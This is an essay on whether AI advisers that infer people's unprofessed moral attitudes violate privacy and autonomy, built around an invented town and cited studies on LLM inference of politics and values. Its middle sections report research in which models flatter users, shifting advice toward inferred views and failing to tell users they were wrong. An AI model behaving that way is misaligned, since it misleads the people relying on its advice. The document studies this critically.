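# Privacy and autonomy objections to aligning AI with inferred, unavowed moral attitudes

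## Moral attitudes that people hold but do not profess

People often hold moral views that they do not state in public. A woman may think that a widely accepted duty is not really a duty but keep this to herself, perhaps because she expects disapproval or considers her view nobody else's business. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build systems that estimate what people value from survey answers, chat histories and other everyday data, and that adjust their behavior to the estimate. When a system infers a view that someone has chosen not to profess, the inference raises moral objections about privacy and about autonomy, which here means a person's authority over what she stands for.

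### An invented example

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, the publicly accepted view is that grown children should take in parents who can no longer live alone. Privately, 400 residents think adult children have no such duty, but only 100 of them say so. The other 300 keep quiet or even repeat the accepted view when the subject comes up. The town's health service offers an AI chatbot that advises residents when a parent falls ill, and the chatbot's developer has to decide what moral outlook its advice will reflect.

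If the adviser follows the professed norm, it will treat home care as the default and a nursing home as a choice that needs an excuse. A son who asks about fees will get the price list and a gentle reminder of what families owe each other. If the adviser follows the inferred private views, it will drop the reminder and tell the son that thoughtful people in his town disagree about the duty. A majority of 600 residents still accept the duty in private, but the share who dissent is four in ten rather than one in ten, which makes it much harder to present the duty as common ground.

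*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on language models as advisers, cites earlier work by Vecchione and Singh for the point that an adviser's stance (validating or directing, balancing perspectives or assigning responsibility) shapes which courses of action people come to see as thinkable.

### Alignment, and why a developer might look past what people say

Alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with human values, or with some other standard that its developers choose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides this into the technical problem of encoding values or principles so that the system reliably acts on them and the normative problem of deciding which ones to encode. He lists six things a system could conform to: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behavior reveals, the preferences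 she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. Whatever the developer picks is the alignment target, though Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, call it the "normative concept" and use "alignment target" for the behavior that developers want from the system. Their review of 281 papers found that researchers often leave the normative concept unspecified.

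In the town, two of Gabriel's candidates, expressed intentions and revealed preferences, can lead to different results. A developer who uses expressed intentions relies on what residents say, while one who uses revealed preferences relies on what their conduct shows, whatever they say. The second developer has already gone beyond the attitudes residents profess, and there are reasons to do so.

Language models learn mostly from text, which contains what people were willing to write down, so the public record may be skewed. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) discusses social desirability bias, the tendency to present oneself in socially acceptable terms, and gives the example of people who temper their opinions to gain acceptance. A model that learned the town's morals from its newspaper and public meetings might put dissent at around 10 percent, though how far public and private views diverge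 in real populations is an empirical matter. The gap also affects how developers grade their models. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) describes new benchmarks that check whether a model captures the spread of moral opinion in a population instead of settling on one answer. A benchmark for this town could use the spread of either public or private opinion, and a model that matched one would fail on the other.

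Another reason is that reform may begin in private conviction. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an early book-length proposal for AI that learns human values statistically, Hibbard wrote that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values. His design therefore relearns people's values at regular intervals. This is a good argument for keeping the target up to date, but it supports using unprofessed views only where change appears in them first. Old prejudices also survive in private after people have stopped voicing them.

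Private norms may also predict conduct better than explicit ones. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that moral norms people follow but cannot put into words usually override explicit ones, though only when people act in private. Families settle much of their care in private. But predicting what families will do does not establish what they should do. Gabriel argues more generally that because people can be mistaken, studying what they choose or believe is not enough to determine what an AI system ought to do. A developer who knew everyone's private opinions would therefore still have to make a moral decision.

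### Four kinds of attitude

To avow a view is to say that you hold it and to become answerable for it. A resident avows a view when she stands up at a meeting and says that children have no duty to take in their parents. Her sister can report that view but cannot avow it for her. Even in small matters, people can believe something without being ready to say it. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a language model answered questions in the voice of each of 20 people who had chatted with a bot for a month, and one reaction was "that's what I believe, but I wouldn't say it that way." That remark was about wording, whereas 300 people in the town would not state their view at all.

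An **avowed attitude** is a moral view that a person openly professes. The 100 outspoken residents hold one. An adviser that counts them accepts what they say about their own views and uncovers nothing, so the privacy and autonomy objections have little force, although a resident may still mind a company using her words in a setting she didn't anticipate.

A **confidentially expressed attitude** is a view that someone deliberately shares in confidence or anonymously. Suppose the town holds a secret ballot on filial duty and most of the silent 300 vote sincerely. They have disclosed their views on the condition that the count can be shared without their names. The privacy objection now applies to any attempt to link a ballot to a voter. The autonomy objection weakens, because the developer is using a view that the voters themselves supplied.

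An **unavowed attitude** is a moral view that a person holds but has chosen not to profess. It need not be a secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* distinguishes privacy from secrecy with the example of medical data, which are private although many people in a health system know them. Similarly, a person may have told her husband a moral view that she keeps from the rest of her town. Because the definition requires a choice, it excludes someone who has said nothing about filial duty only because she has never had occasion to discuss it, though an observer could not tell her silence from that of someone withholding a view.

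Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, had a language model rate the values that people expressed in their chat histories. In pilot tests without a "no data" option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up. Several people in pilot sessions also said they had held back conversations they considered too sensitive, even after learning that nobody would retain the raw text. The privacy and autonomy objections both apply most directly to an unavowed attitude, because the person who holds it knows what she thinks and has decided whom to tell.

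An **implicit attitude** is an evaluative tendency that shows in a person's behavior and that they may not recognize or accept as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but might still associate women with the home. A similar case in the town would be a resident who sincerely accepts the duty to take in her parents, yet every question she asks the adviser drifts toward nursing homes. She is unaware of any conflicting attitude, so she has not chosen to keep one private.

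The privacy objection still partly applies to her, because the system may learn something about her that she would not want known. The autonomy objection takes another form, because the system attributes to her a view that she would disown. Its estimate also contradicts what she sincerely says about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes one account of what is special about self-knowledge, on which people's pronouncements about their own minds are presumed true.

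Writers on bias often conflate unavowed and implicit attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*, a common view is that a bias is implicit when a person is "unwilling or unable" to report it. That would include both the silent 300, who are unwilling, and Frank, who is unable. In 1995, the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined implicit attitudes as only those whose sources people fail to identify, or misidentify, through introspection.

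It is also hard to say which view someone "really" holds. Koo and colleagues describe a woman who argues for her own judgment with a colleague but defers to her mother on the same question. Their system builds a separate profile for each relationship and treats none as the authentic one. They also warn against automatically reading what people express as a noisy sign of an underlying trait. Someone who talks of duty with her mother and of freedom with her friends may be sincere with both.

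### Avowed norms and avowable norms

Residents have avowed a norm only if they have said they hold it. A **publicly avowable norm** is one that people could openly profess and defend to those it affects, whether or not they have done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) makes a similar distinction between actual and hypothetical publicity, and introduces hypothetical publicity with a test that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. He had an ideal, rational public in mind, so a principle can pass even if real neighbors would shout it down. It can also pass without anyone ever having announced it. The test only rules principles out, so passing it does not make a principle right. *Publicity in morality* (2010) discusses a fuller requirement,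 that moral rules be suitable for people to know widely, teach, and use to justify their conduct to others.

Few residents of the town avow the view that children have no duty to take in ailing parents, but it may well be avowable. A daughter could tell her father that she will find him good care and visit often, but that she does not owe him a room in her house, and explain why. By contrast, some families may act on the principle that one should keep a parent at home so that care fees do not use up the inheritance, but hardly anyone could defend that principle to the parent. The professed norm may also be hard to defend openly, for instance if everybody who says "children" means daughters. An AI adviser built on avowable norms could therefore differ from one built on avowed norms.

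Not every philosopher accepts that a sound moral principle must be one that can be advocated publicly. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that it may be right to do, and to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He thought, for example, that if people generally recognized lying as legitimate, the sentiment against it would decay. Someone who agreed with Sidgwick might think that some families may decline to take in a parent as long as few people say so, because open talk would weaken family bonds for everyone. Her silence would then be part of her moral position, and an AI adviser that repeated her view in thousands of conversations would defeat the purpose of that silence.

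### Inferring, using and revealing

A system can infer an unavowed attitude, use it, or disclose it, and each can be wrong without the others. Writers on privacy already make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Katell and Moore, who define the right to privacy as covering control over both access to personal information and its uses. It also reports that the legal scholar William Prosser listed public disclosure of embarrassing facts separately from intrusion.

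**Inferring** is drawing the conclusion. An individual inference concerns what a particular resident believes, while an aggregate inference concerns how common a view is in the town, without ascribing it to anyone. Either can rest on slight evidence. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes test conversations for AI models in which the user never states the fact to be inferred. In one, the user asks for low-sugar snacks and mentions that her mother has been nagging her since a doctor prescribed the mother metformin, a diabetes drug. A perceptive reader concludes that diabetes runs on the mother's side of the family. A question about nursing-home fees might similarly hint at a view of filial duty, though the accuracy of such guesses is a separate issue.

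**Using** a conclusion about someone's attitudes means letting it change what the system does. One prompt in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) separates inference from use by having the model mark the implicit preferences in each past conversation "Apply" or "Suppress" before it writes its answer. A system can therefore infer a preference without using it. It can also use an attitude without explicitly inferring it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, so a model trained on how residents react when a neighbor's father enters a home could adopt their view even though nobody had stated it. People may object to use even when they think the inference is correct. Of the 20 participants Yun and colleagues interviewed, 18 agreed that the system's map of their conversations was accurate,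 and 17 worried about companies using the technology. The sample is small, and the question was not specifically about moral views.

**Revealing** a view means making it known to someone else. The care adviser could do this without mentioning anyone's beliefs. Suppose a brother and sister share an account, and he infers her view when he notices that the adviser has stopped suggesting that their mother move in with her. Revealing her view in this way might be wrong even if she had told the adviser about it herself and welcomed its help.

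### The two objections

Hibbard called the AI agents in his own proposal "very intrusive" and suggested a contract in which people consent to a system modeling them in exchange for a say in what it does. He also considered two ways of opting out. Under the milder one, a person declines to interact with the system, but it still observes her and models her values. Under the stricter one, the system leaves her out of its model and sees her only incidentally. Her values then have no direct influence, and only the compassion of others protects her. The 300 silent residents face much the same alternatives if the developer never asks them anything.

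Alan Westin defined privacy in 1967 as people's claim to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them, a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls classic. The privacy objection is that a system takes this control away from a resident when it infers, acts on or reveals a view she has not avowed.

The autonomy objection is that a person has authority over which moral views she puts forward as her own, as part of being at least a co-author of her life. A system that counts its prediction of her view as her contribution to the town's norms replaces a declaration that only she can make, even if the prediction is correct.

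## How AI systems infer unstated moral attitudes and act on them

Both objections assume that a system can learn something about what the 300 silent residents believe and will act differently as a result. Researchers have tested both assumptions on chatbots, but mostly with party politics and general values rather than opinions on a particular moral question.

### From messages to a profile

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, adapted an existing design to show ChatGPT users what a model could conclude from their chat histories. A language model first extracts observations, which record what the user wrote. It then combines related observations into inferences, which go beyond what the user stated, and gives each a confidence level. In the researchers' example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions that she woke up with a fever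 again, and offers to send a client some work that night. The system infers with 78 percent confidence that she may feel pressure to work while sick.

The care adviser in the invented town could work the same way. It might observe that a resident asked twice about nursing-home fees and once about how to tell her father that he can't move in, and infer with 70 percent confidence that she thinks she has no obligation to take him in. That figure is the model's rating of its own guess, so it is useful only if guesses with higher ratings are more often correct.

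The result can then go to several places, including memory, the information about a user that a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory can hold psychological material as well as facts, such as a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. Users can inspect only part of what such systems keep. In the audit reported in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), ChatGPT's visible memory contained 39.8 percent of the personal attributes in the test and Claude's contained 25.3 percent, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none. Asking the assistants about specific attributes revealed more of them.

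A system can add an inference stored in its memory to the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. A developer can also train a model on people's reactions. If users give higher ratings to answers that fit their views, training on those ratings rewards the model for fitting those views. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human feedback can make models more likely to agree with a user's preferred answer. When this happens, users' views shape the model's general behavior, and there may be no file about any individual user to inspect or delete.

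### Guessing a person's politics

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested how well language models can tell American Republicans from Democrats by what they write online. One sample consisted of 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had stated their party. The other came from Reddit, where users do not state a party, so the researchers selected and labeled people whose comments were well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum. This gave them 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats. They showed the models only the comments these people had written outside the two forums. To check the labels, five human annotators read samples of the comments, and their majority vote matched the label 92 percent of the time.

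GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B read one text at a time, guessed the author's party and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the guesses with the F1 measure, which penalizes both wrong attributions and missed ones. In this test, random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect guessing 1. Guesses from single texts scored only 0.53 to 0.65 overall, but GPT-4o's scores varied with its confidence, from close to chance for its least confident guesses to above 0.8 for its most confident ones.

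Lee and colleagues therefore tried three ways of combining the guesses about each person. Suppose a model reads five texts by one woman. It guesses Republican three times, with confidence 2, 2 and 1, and Democrat twice, with confidence 5 and 4.

- **Majority vote** counts every guess equally, so the result is Republican by three to two.
- **The confidence-weighted average** counts each guess in proportion to its confidence. Republican gets 5 points and Democrat 9, so the result is Democrat.
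- **The maximum-confidence method** keeps only the guesses with the highest confidence and takes a majority among those. Here it keeps one guess, and the result is again Democrat.

The maximum-confidence method did best in 10 of 12 comparisons. With GPT-4o it produced these scores:

| Sample | Single non-political texts | Non-political texts, combined per person | Political texts, combined per person |
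|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, avoiding politics gave people little protection. The models still did well after the researchers filtered out texts that might contain explicit political content. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 on texts about religion and 0.687 on texts about health, and it did worse on sports, music and fashion. The guesses were more confident when texts contained words such as "abortion" and "tax", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

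These scores may not hold for people who hide their political views. The researchers needed to know a person's party to grade a guess, so they sampled only people who had declared it or had been active in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to reveal their politics. People who take care to hide a view may also write more guardedly, and the study could not include them.

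Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. A newer model would probably score higher, although it could not detect attitudes that a person's writing gives no sign of. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their usual questions for two weeks, then had two models from 2025 describe each student's politics. 71 percent of the students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's understanding of their politics as somewhat accurate, and 45 percent said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. The models sometimes declined to guess, typically because the conversations had revealed nothing political.

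Even a perfect guess about party would be only a proxy for a moral attitude. Two Republicans can disagree about whether a daughter must take in her father. Suppose the town's adults divide equally between two parties, 55 percent of one party and 25 percent of the other privately deny the duty, and a model identifies each adult's party with 80 percent accuracy. Among the residents it assigns to the first party, the share who deny the duty is 0.8 × 55 percent plus 0.2 × 25 percent, or 49 percent. The developer already knew that 40 percent of the town denies the duty, so he learns very little about any one resident's view from a fairly accurate guess about party.

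### Reading values from a month of chats

General values are closer to moral attitudes than party labels are. In a study by Yun and colleagues, 20 participants chatted with a bot for about a month. They also answered a standard psychological questionnaire on a six-point scale. Its 57 items, for example on how important it is to a person that their country is secure and stable, give scores for 19 values, including achievement, humility and tradition. A language model then answered the same items on the participants' behalf, using only the chats, and the researchers compared its answers with theirs.

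The model gave exactly the participant's answer 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. Two people choosing answers at random would agree exactly 16.7 percent of the time and come within one point 44.4 percent of the time. The model had clearly learned something from the chats, but less than 63.6 percent might suggest. Across the 19 values, its scores correlated moderately with the participants' own, at about 0.58.

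Some values were much easier to infer than others. The researchers also calculated weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance. It was 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement, but only 0.15 for tradition and 0.01 for the freedom to develop one's own ideas. On that last value, the model still came within one point of the participants' ratings 74.6 percent of the time. This could happen if nearly everybody rated the value highly and the model did the same, without being able to tell participants apart.

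The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. If the care adviser had the same bias, it would overestimate dissent in a town where the accepted view is traditional.

Another error was to treat silence as indifference. One participant, who had never discussed national security with the bot, rated the item 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2 on his behalf, with the explanation that he did not really think about it. When he read the explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. This is a serious fault in a system meant to detect unavowed attitudes, because people who keep a view private leave this kind of gap. In other cases the model relied on irrelevant details. It inferred that another participant did not care about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

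Participants nevertheless took the results seriously. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 said the profile from their own questionnaire represented their values better, while five chose the model's. One of the five said she had misread some of the questions. A PhD student said that his wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat" and conceded that the model sometimes captured his real position better than he had. A mismatch between the two profiles may therefore come from errors in the questionnaire answers, and the study had no third measure to show which profile was more accurate. By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. The 20 participants had an average age of 23 and came from the researchers' own networks.

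In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 regular ChatGPT users examined 215 inferences about themselves and on average felt more curiosity than distress. Most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was correct and they wanted it hidden. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but less so with advertisers and outside apps using them. However, they had volunteered to look at the inferences in a research tool, and people who discovered by accident that a company had profiled them might react less calmly.

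### How an inferred view changes the answers

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, examined whether ChatGPT adapts to a user's politics when the user has never named a party. They invented two users, one with typical Republican opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programs, and one with typical Democratic opinions on them. They supplied these opinions through ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

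When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT with the Republican opinions in its custom instructions proposed securing the border, supporting local school choice and making government more accountable. With the Democratic opinions, it proposed better funding for public schools, electoral reform and clean energy. Neither user had mentioned immigration or climate, so ChatGPT had extended four opinions into a wider political outlook. ChatGPT's answers to questions about scientific news and the effects of climate change were much more uniform.

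In this small study of GPT-4o, the researchers asked most questions only once per condition, so some of the differences may be random. Word overlap between the two Republican versions, at 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, was no higher than between the Republican and Democratic versions that used memory, at 0.24. The evidence therefore comes from the content of the answers, which the researchers judged by reading them. The invented users had also told ChatGPT their opinions outright, and it inferred the rest of their politics. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu point out that real people's opinions need not follow the party they vote for.

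Jain and colleagues used real conversations to study sycophancy, which *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines as a model's tendency to align with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving a neutral or objective view. After two weeks of conversations, GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each suggested and explained government policies on topics such as taxes and immigration, once with a student's conversation history and once without it. The students rated how closely each answer matched their own political views on a scale from 1 to 4.

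Having the history made no significant difference by itself. The answers moved toward a student's views only when the model could describe those views accurately. Compared with cases where the model could not infer any views, answers shifted by about a quarter of a point for GPT 4.1 Mini and close to half a point for Claude when the model's understanding was "very accurate", though nobody had told the models to tailor their answers. The shift is modest, and the study cannot prove that the inference caused it, since conversations that reveal a person's politics may differ in other ways, but it is what one would expect if models use what they can infer.

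The same researchers also tested personal advice, which is closer to what the care adviser does. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing cases in which the forum had decided against the writer. They counted how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Giving the model a memory profile of a student raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, the newest model in the test, showed no significant change, so the effect is not inevitable. The effect also does not depend on understanding the user correctly. In some models, unrelated conversations with no information about the user also increased agreement, and how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. A son who asks the adviser whether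 he was wrong to refuse his mother a room might get reassurance that has little to do with his actual views.

Behavior tailored to a person can also reveal private information about them to others. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) told three recent models to protect privacy. The models almost never named a user's health condition, religion or financial trouble, but a second model could still guess this information from their replies in 16 to 25 percent of cases.

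### What an error rate means for the silent residents

In the town, 900 of the 1,000 adults do not profess the view that children have no duty to take in their parents. Of these, 300 hold it privately and 600 do not. Suppose the adviser's test is 80 percent accurate for both groups, about the same as GPT-4o's best result with non-political text on Reddit.

| | Flagged as holding the view | Not flagged | Total |
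|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the view | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Do not hold it | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 360 | 540 | 900 |

The test flags 360 people, and 120 of them, one in three, do not hold the view. This share is higher than the 20 percent error rate because more people lack the view than hold it, and it rises as the view becomes rarer. If only 60 of the 900 held the view, the same test would flag 48 people correctly and 168 wrongly, so nearly four in five flags would be mistakes. This matters for unavowed attitudes because the views people most want to hide may well be rare.

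A developer could act only on the most confident guesses. Suppose a stricter version of the test finds half of the 300 people who hold the view and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 600 who don't. It would then flag 150 people correctly and 30 wrongly, which reduces the share of flags that are wrong to one in six. It would also miss the other 150 people who hold the view, and the adviser would keep treating them as supporters of the accepted norm.

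Errors are less of a problem when estimating how many people in the whole town hold the view. If *h* of the 900 hold it, the original test should flag 0.8*h* + 0.2(900 − *h*) people. Setting this equal to the 360 flagged gives *h* = 300, the true number. A developer who knows the error rates can correct the total this way, but he can't tell from this calculation which 120 of the 360 were flagged by mistake.

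The developer would have to know the test's error rates for silent people in particular, which are hard to measure because the silent residents would have to tell him what they think. If guarded writing meant that the test identified only 60 percent of the 300 who hold the view, it would flag 180 of them along with the same 120 people who don't, and two in five flags would be wrong.

### Whether data reveal convictions by themselves

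Many laws give special protection to categories such as health and religion. Protecting religion would seem pointless if AI could infer a person's religion from her shopping or electricity use, and some writers on privacy have responded to AI's powers of inference with resignation. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) uses the term "privacy nihilism" for giving up on such categories because AI can supposedly infer "everything from everything". It argues that this belief overestimates AI.

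Engelmann and Nissenbaum mainly object to what they call conceptual overfitting, in which developers make a complicated concept fit whatever data they can easily get, even if the data represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it. They compare this to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. One of their examples is political orientation. Developers typically train a model to find patterns in likes, numbers of friends and other profile data from users who have disclosed their party, then apply it to users who have disclosed nothing. The model measures how closely the second group resembles the first, although it appears to discover their politics. Engelmann and Nissenbaum consider political orientation a fluid and contested idea, and they argue that nobody can judge whether data capture it without first defining it.

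They find similar shortcuts later in the process. When human annotators disagree about how to label an example, developers usually take a majority vote, which leaves one supposedly correct answer and hides the disagreement. Some projects also base one inference on another, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. In one case, researchers inferred a person's movements from her phone's motion sensor, then inferred her emotions from those movements. Errors can build up at each step, as they did above in the inferences from a resident's writing to her party and from her party to her view of filial duty.

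A high accuracy score doesn't establish that a model works. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a model "works" if it predicts political party from faces with 72 percent accuracy, and say that no one, themselves included, seems able to tell how much accuracy is enough. Someone also has to choose a cut-off. If a model gives a person an 80 percent probability of belonging in a category, she is included with a cut-off of 79 percent but not with one of 81.

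The developer in the town would face the conceptual problem immediately. One resident may think that children owe their parents nothing, another that they owe care but not a room, and a third that they owe a room unless providing one would ruin their own health. A fourth fully accepts the duty and asks about nursing-home fees because her father needs a nurse at night. All four might send the adviser much the same messages. A label such as "denies filial duty" would group some of them together, and more data would not tell the developer which views the label should cover.

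The criticism applies less well to language models than to the systems Engelmann and Nissenbaum mostly discuss. Lee and colleagues did not train their models on labeled users, and much of the text was relevant to what the models were guessing. What someone writes about religion is reasonable evidence of her politics, as a question about how to refuse a parent is of her views on filial duty, so it is unsurprising that religion gave better results than music. But even a guess based on a crude resemblance can beat chance, and a company can act on it whether or not it amounts to knowledge of what someone believes. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inference poses unprecedented challenges to privacy regulation. In the town, the adviser would treat 120 people as holding a conviction they do not hold, and they could not correct the guess unless the adviser showed it to them.

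## Whether an inference can violate the right to privacy

Suppose Nora is one of the 300 silent residents of the town. Over a year she writes about forty signed posts on a public forum for people who care for a parent. She says her father has moved into a nursing home, compares fees, and tells an exhausted man who has taken in his mother that nobody could blame him for stopping. When another member asks her directly whether children must take in their parents, she says she would rather keep her opinion to herself. A language model reads the posts and correctly infers that she thinks children have no such duty. Nora publicly posted everything the model read, so it isn't obvious that anybody has wronged her.

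Philosophers disagree about whether an inference can violate the right to privacy. Their examples mostly involve photographs, illnesses and votes, but their arguments also apply to moral views with few changes.

### What people give up by publishing

The dispute starts with a 1975 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson, who doubted that privacy needs a right of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that other rights, chiefly to property and bodily security, explain equally well whatever a right to privacy protects. Lecture notes from Pomona College give the example of a man who owns a watch and has a right that others not look at it without his permission. He tacitly gives permission when he wears the watch in public, but not when he leaves it at home.

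Thomson thought that a person can waive her right to privacy, and so release others from a duty they owe her, without meaning to. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, retell her example of a man who owns a picture. In three cases, he invites someone to look at it, makes her look, or lets her look. In the other two, he wants nobody to see it, but he leaves it where a visitor would have to go to some trouble not to look, or where nobody could reasonably know that it belongs to anyone. Thomson held that he has waived his right in all five cases.

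She didn't discuss what a viewer may conclude from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson, who reject her view, think her reasoning covers these conclusions too. If the picture shows the owner in high school, a viewer might work out which school he attended and how happy he was there, and on her reasoning he would have waived his privacy over those facts as well.

On this reading, Nora has no complaint about the model, and she would have little complaint about a neighbor who spread its conclusion. In a passage in Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*, Thomson wrote that people have no right not to be gossiped about, as long as the gossips got their information without violating any right or confidence. She conceded that such behavior can be unkind. She said that passers-by who stop to listen to a couple shouting near an open window are at worst "Not Nice."

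Andrei Marmor agrees with Thomson that a violation depends mostly on how someone obtains information, but he thinks privacy protects an interest of its own. In an abstract that appears in *Marmor on Privacy* (2014), he describes this as an interest in having "a reasonable measure of control" over how people present themselves to others. This control requires information to flow in a fairly secure and predictable way, and someone violates a person's right by manipulating this environment to reduce that person's control without justification. Rumbold and Wilson explain that the control need only be reasonable because people can't fully control how others see them and shouldn't have too much control over it.

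Nora helps people on the forum without declaring an opinion, but she lets her husband see that she has a firm one. Marmor's account gives weight to her ability to show different sides of herself to different people, which the model's conclusion undermines. It is less clear whether anyone has manipulated her environment. A neighbor who guesses her view from her posts has not, but a company that runs the whole forum through a language model arguably has, because members can no longer predict what readers will learn from a question about fees. So a company might wrong Nora by drawing the same conclusion that a neighbor could draw innocently.

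### Waiving a right by accident

Rumbold and Wilson object that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in her car has not given the car away. A man who lends his neighbor a key to come in and water the flowers has not agreed to let the neighbor swim in the pool, even though the key also gives access to it.

They think Thomson confuses waiving a right with making a duty impossible to fulfill. If your neighbors argue so loudly that you can't help hearing them, you can't have a duty not to hear. But you can still avoid listening closely or repeating what you heard, so those duties remain.

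They therefore judge privacy by what a person meant to make public, and they apply the same test to inferences. The test produces seven categories, shown here with examples from Nora's case.

| Information | Example | Does Nora have a right to privacy over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private | What she tells her husband about her father | Yes |
| Always public | The nursing home's address | No, she never had one |
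| Once private, published on purpose | Her father's move to the home | No, she waived it |
| Once private, published by accident | A letter to her sister that she attaches to a post by mistake | Yes |
| Inferred from a deliberate post, as she intended | That her father can no longer live alone | No, she waived it |
| Inferred from a deliberate post, against her intention | Her view that children have no duty to take in parents | Yes |
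| Inferred from an accidental disclosure | The same view, if a reader gathers it from the letter | Yes |

Rumbold and Wilson support the claim about unintended inferences with the case of Annabel, a famous actress who hides her rare genetic disorder. She donates her DNA to research and posts the sequence online under her name, unaware that an expert could diagnose her from it. Brian, a researcher, makes the diagnosis and tells the newspapers. On Thomson's view, he has not violated any of Annabel's rights, but Rumbold and Wilson think he plainly has.

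Their real-life example is Samaritans Radar, a web app that the British and Irish suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. A Twitter user could sign up to have Radar scan the public tweets of everyone he followed and alert him when someone seemed to be "going through a tough time." Radar did this without the knowledge or consent of the people who wrote the tweets. Samaritans said that privacy was "not an issue" because all the data were public. Within days a petition accused the charity of breaching people's privacy, and it withdrew the app for good nine days after the launch.

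Both examples combine inferring with revealing. Brian went to the press and Radar sent alerts, so people who object to them may object mainly to the disclosure. A third case involves only inference. Annabel tells Sherlock Holmes some stories at a party, and he deduces her condition from them but says nothing. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy as soon as he makes an effort to work it out. They also accept that you infringe your sister's right if you study her behavior at a family dinner to find out whether she has lost the job she is pretending to have.

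They qualify this in two ways. First, infringing a right, as they use the term, is not always wrong overall. You might be justified in telling the family about your sister's job so that they can help her, and a detective may be justified in investigating a suspect's private life. Second, the right does not cover judgments of character, because whether a person is wise or moral is for the moral community to decide. Nora can tell some people her view of filial duty and keep it from others, so the right can protect that view. But if a neighbor reads her posts and decides that she is cold, the neighbor has judged her character, and she has no privacy claim against that.

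Lastly, the duty applies only where there is reason to think that the person wanted to keep the information private. Without this limit, nobody could analyze anything that might once have been private. The limit also leads Rumbold and Wilson to agree with Thomson about the picture that nobody could connect with an owner, although they deny that the owner has waived anything. It gives data analysts a fairly simple rule, which is not to infer or disclose what they have reason to believe someone wanted to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson think this rule permits searching tweets for signs of flu, which carries no stigma, but not for suicidal thoughts.

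How the rule applies to the town depends on whose expectations count. Most of Nora's neighbors accept the duty and have nothing to hide, so a developer who consulted them might conclude that opinions about parents are no more sensitive than flu. Rumbold and Wilson discuss a similar problem with a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down, which might seem harmless to an English villager who knew nothing of her customs. They answer that a reasonable person also considers the norms of minorities someone may belong to. A developer looking for unavowed dissent can hardly claim ignorance, since he expects to find people who have kept quiet.

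The account is less clear about people who know what AI can infer and post anyway. Rumbold and Wilson say the right covers information that a person did not realize others could infer. Nora might realize that others could infer her view and still not intend to tell anyone, just as a person who speaks on a crowded train knows that strangers may hear but does not intend to tell them anything. If that knowledge were enough to waive the right, every news report about what AI can infer would leave people with less privacy.

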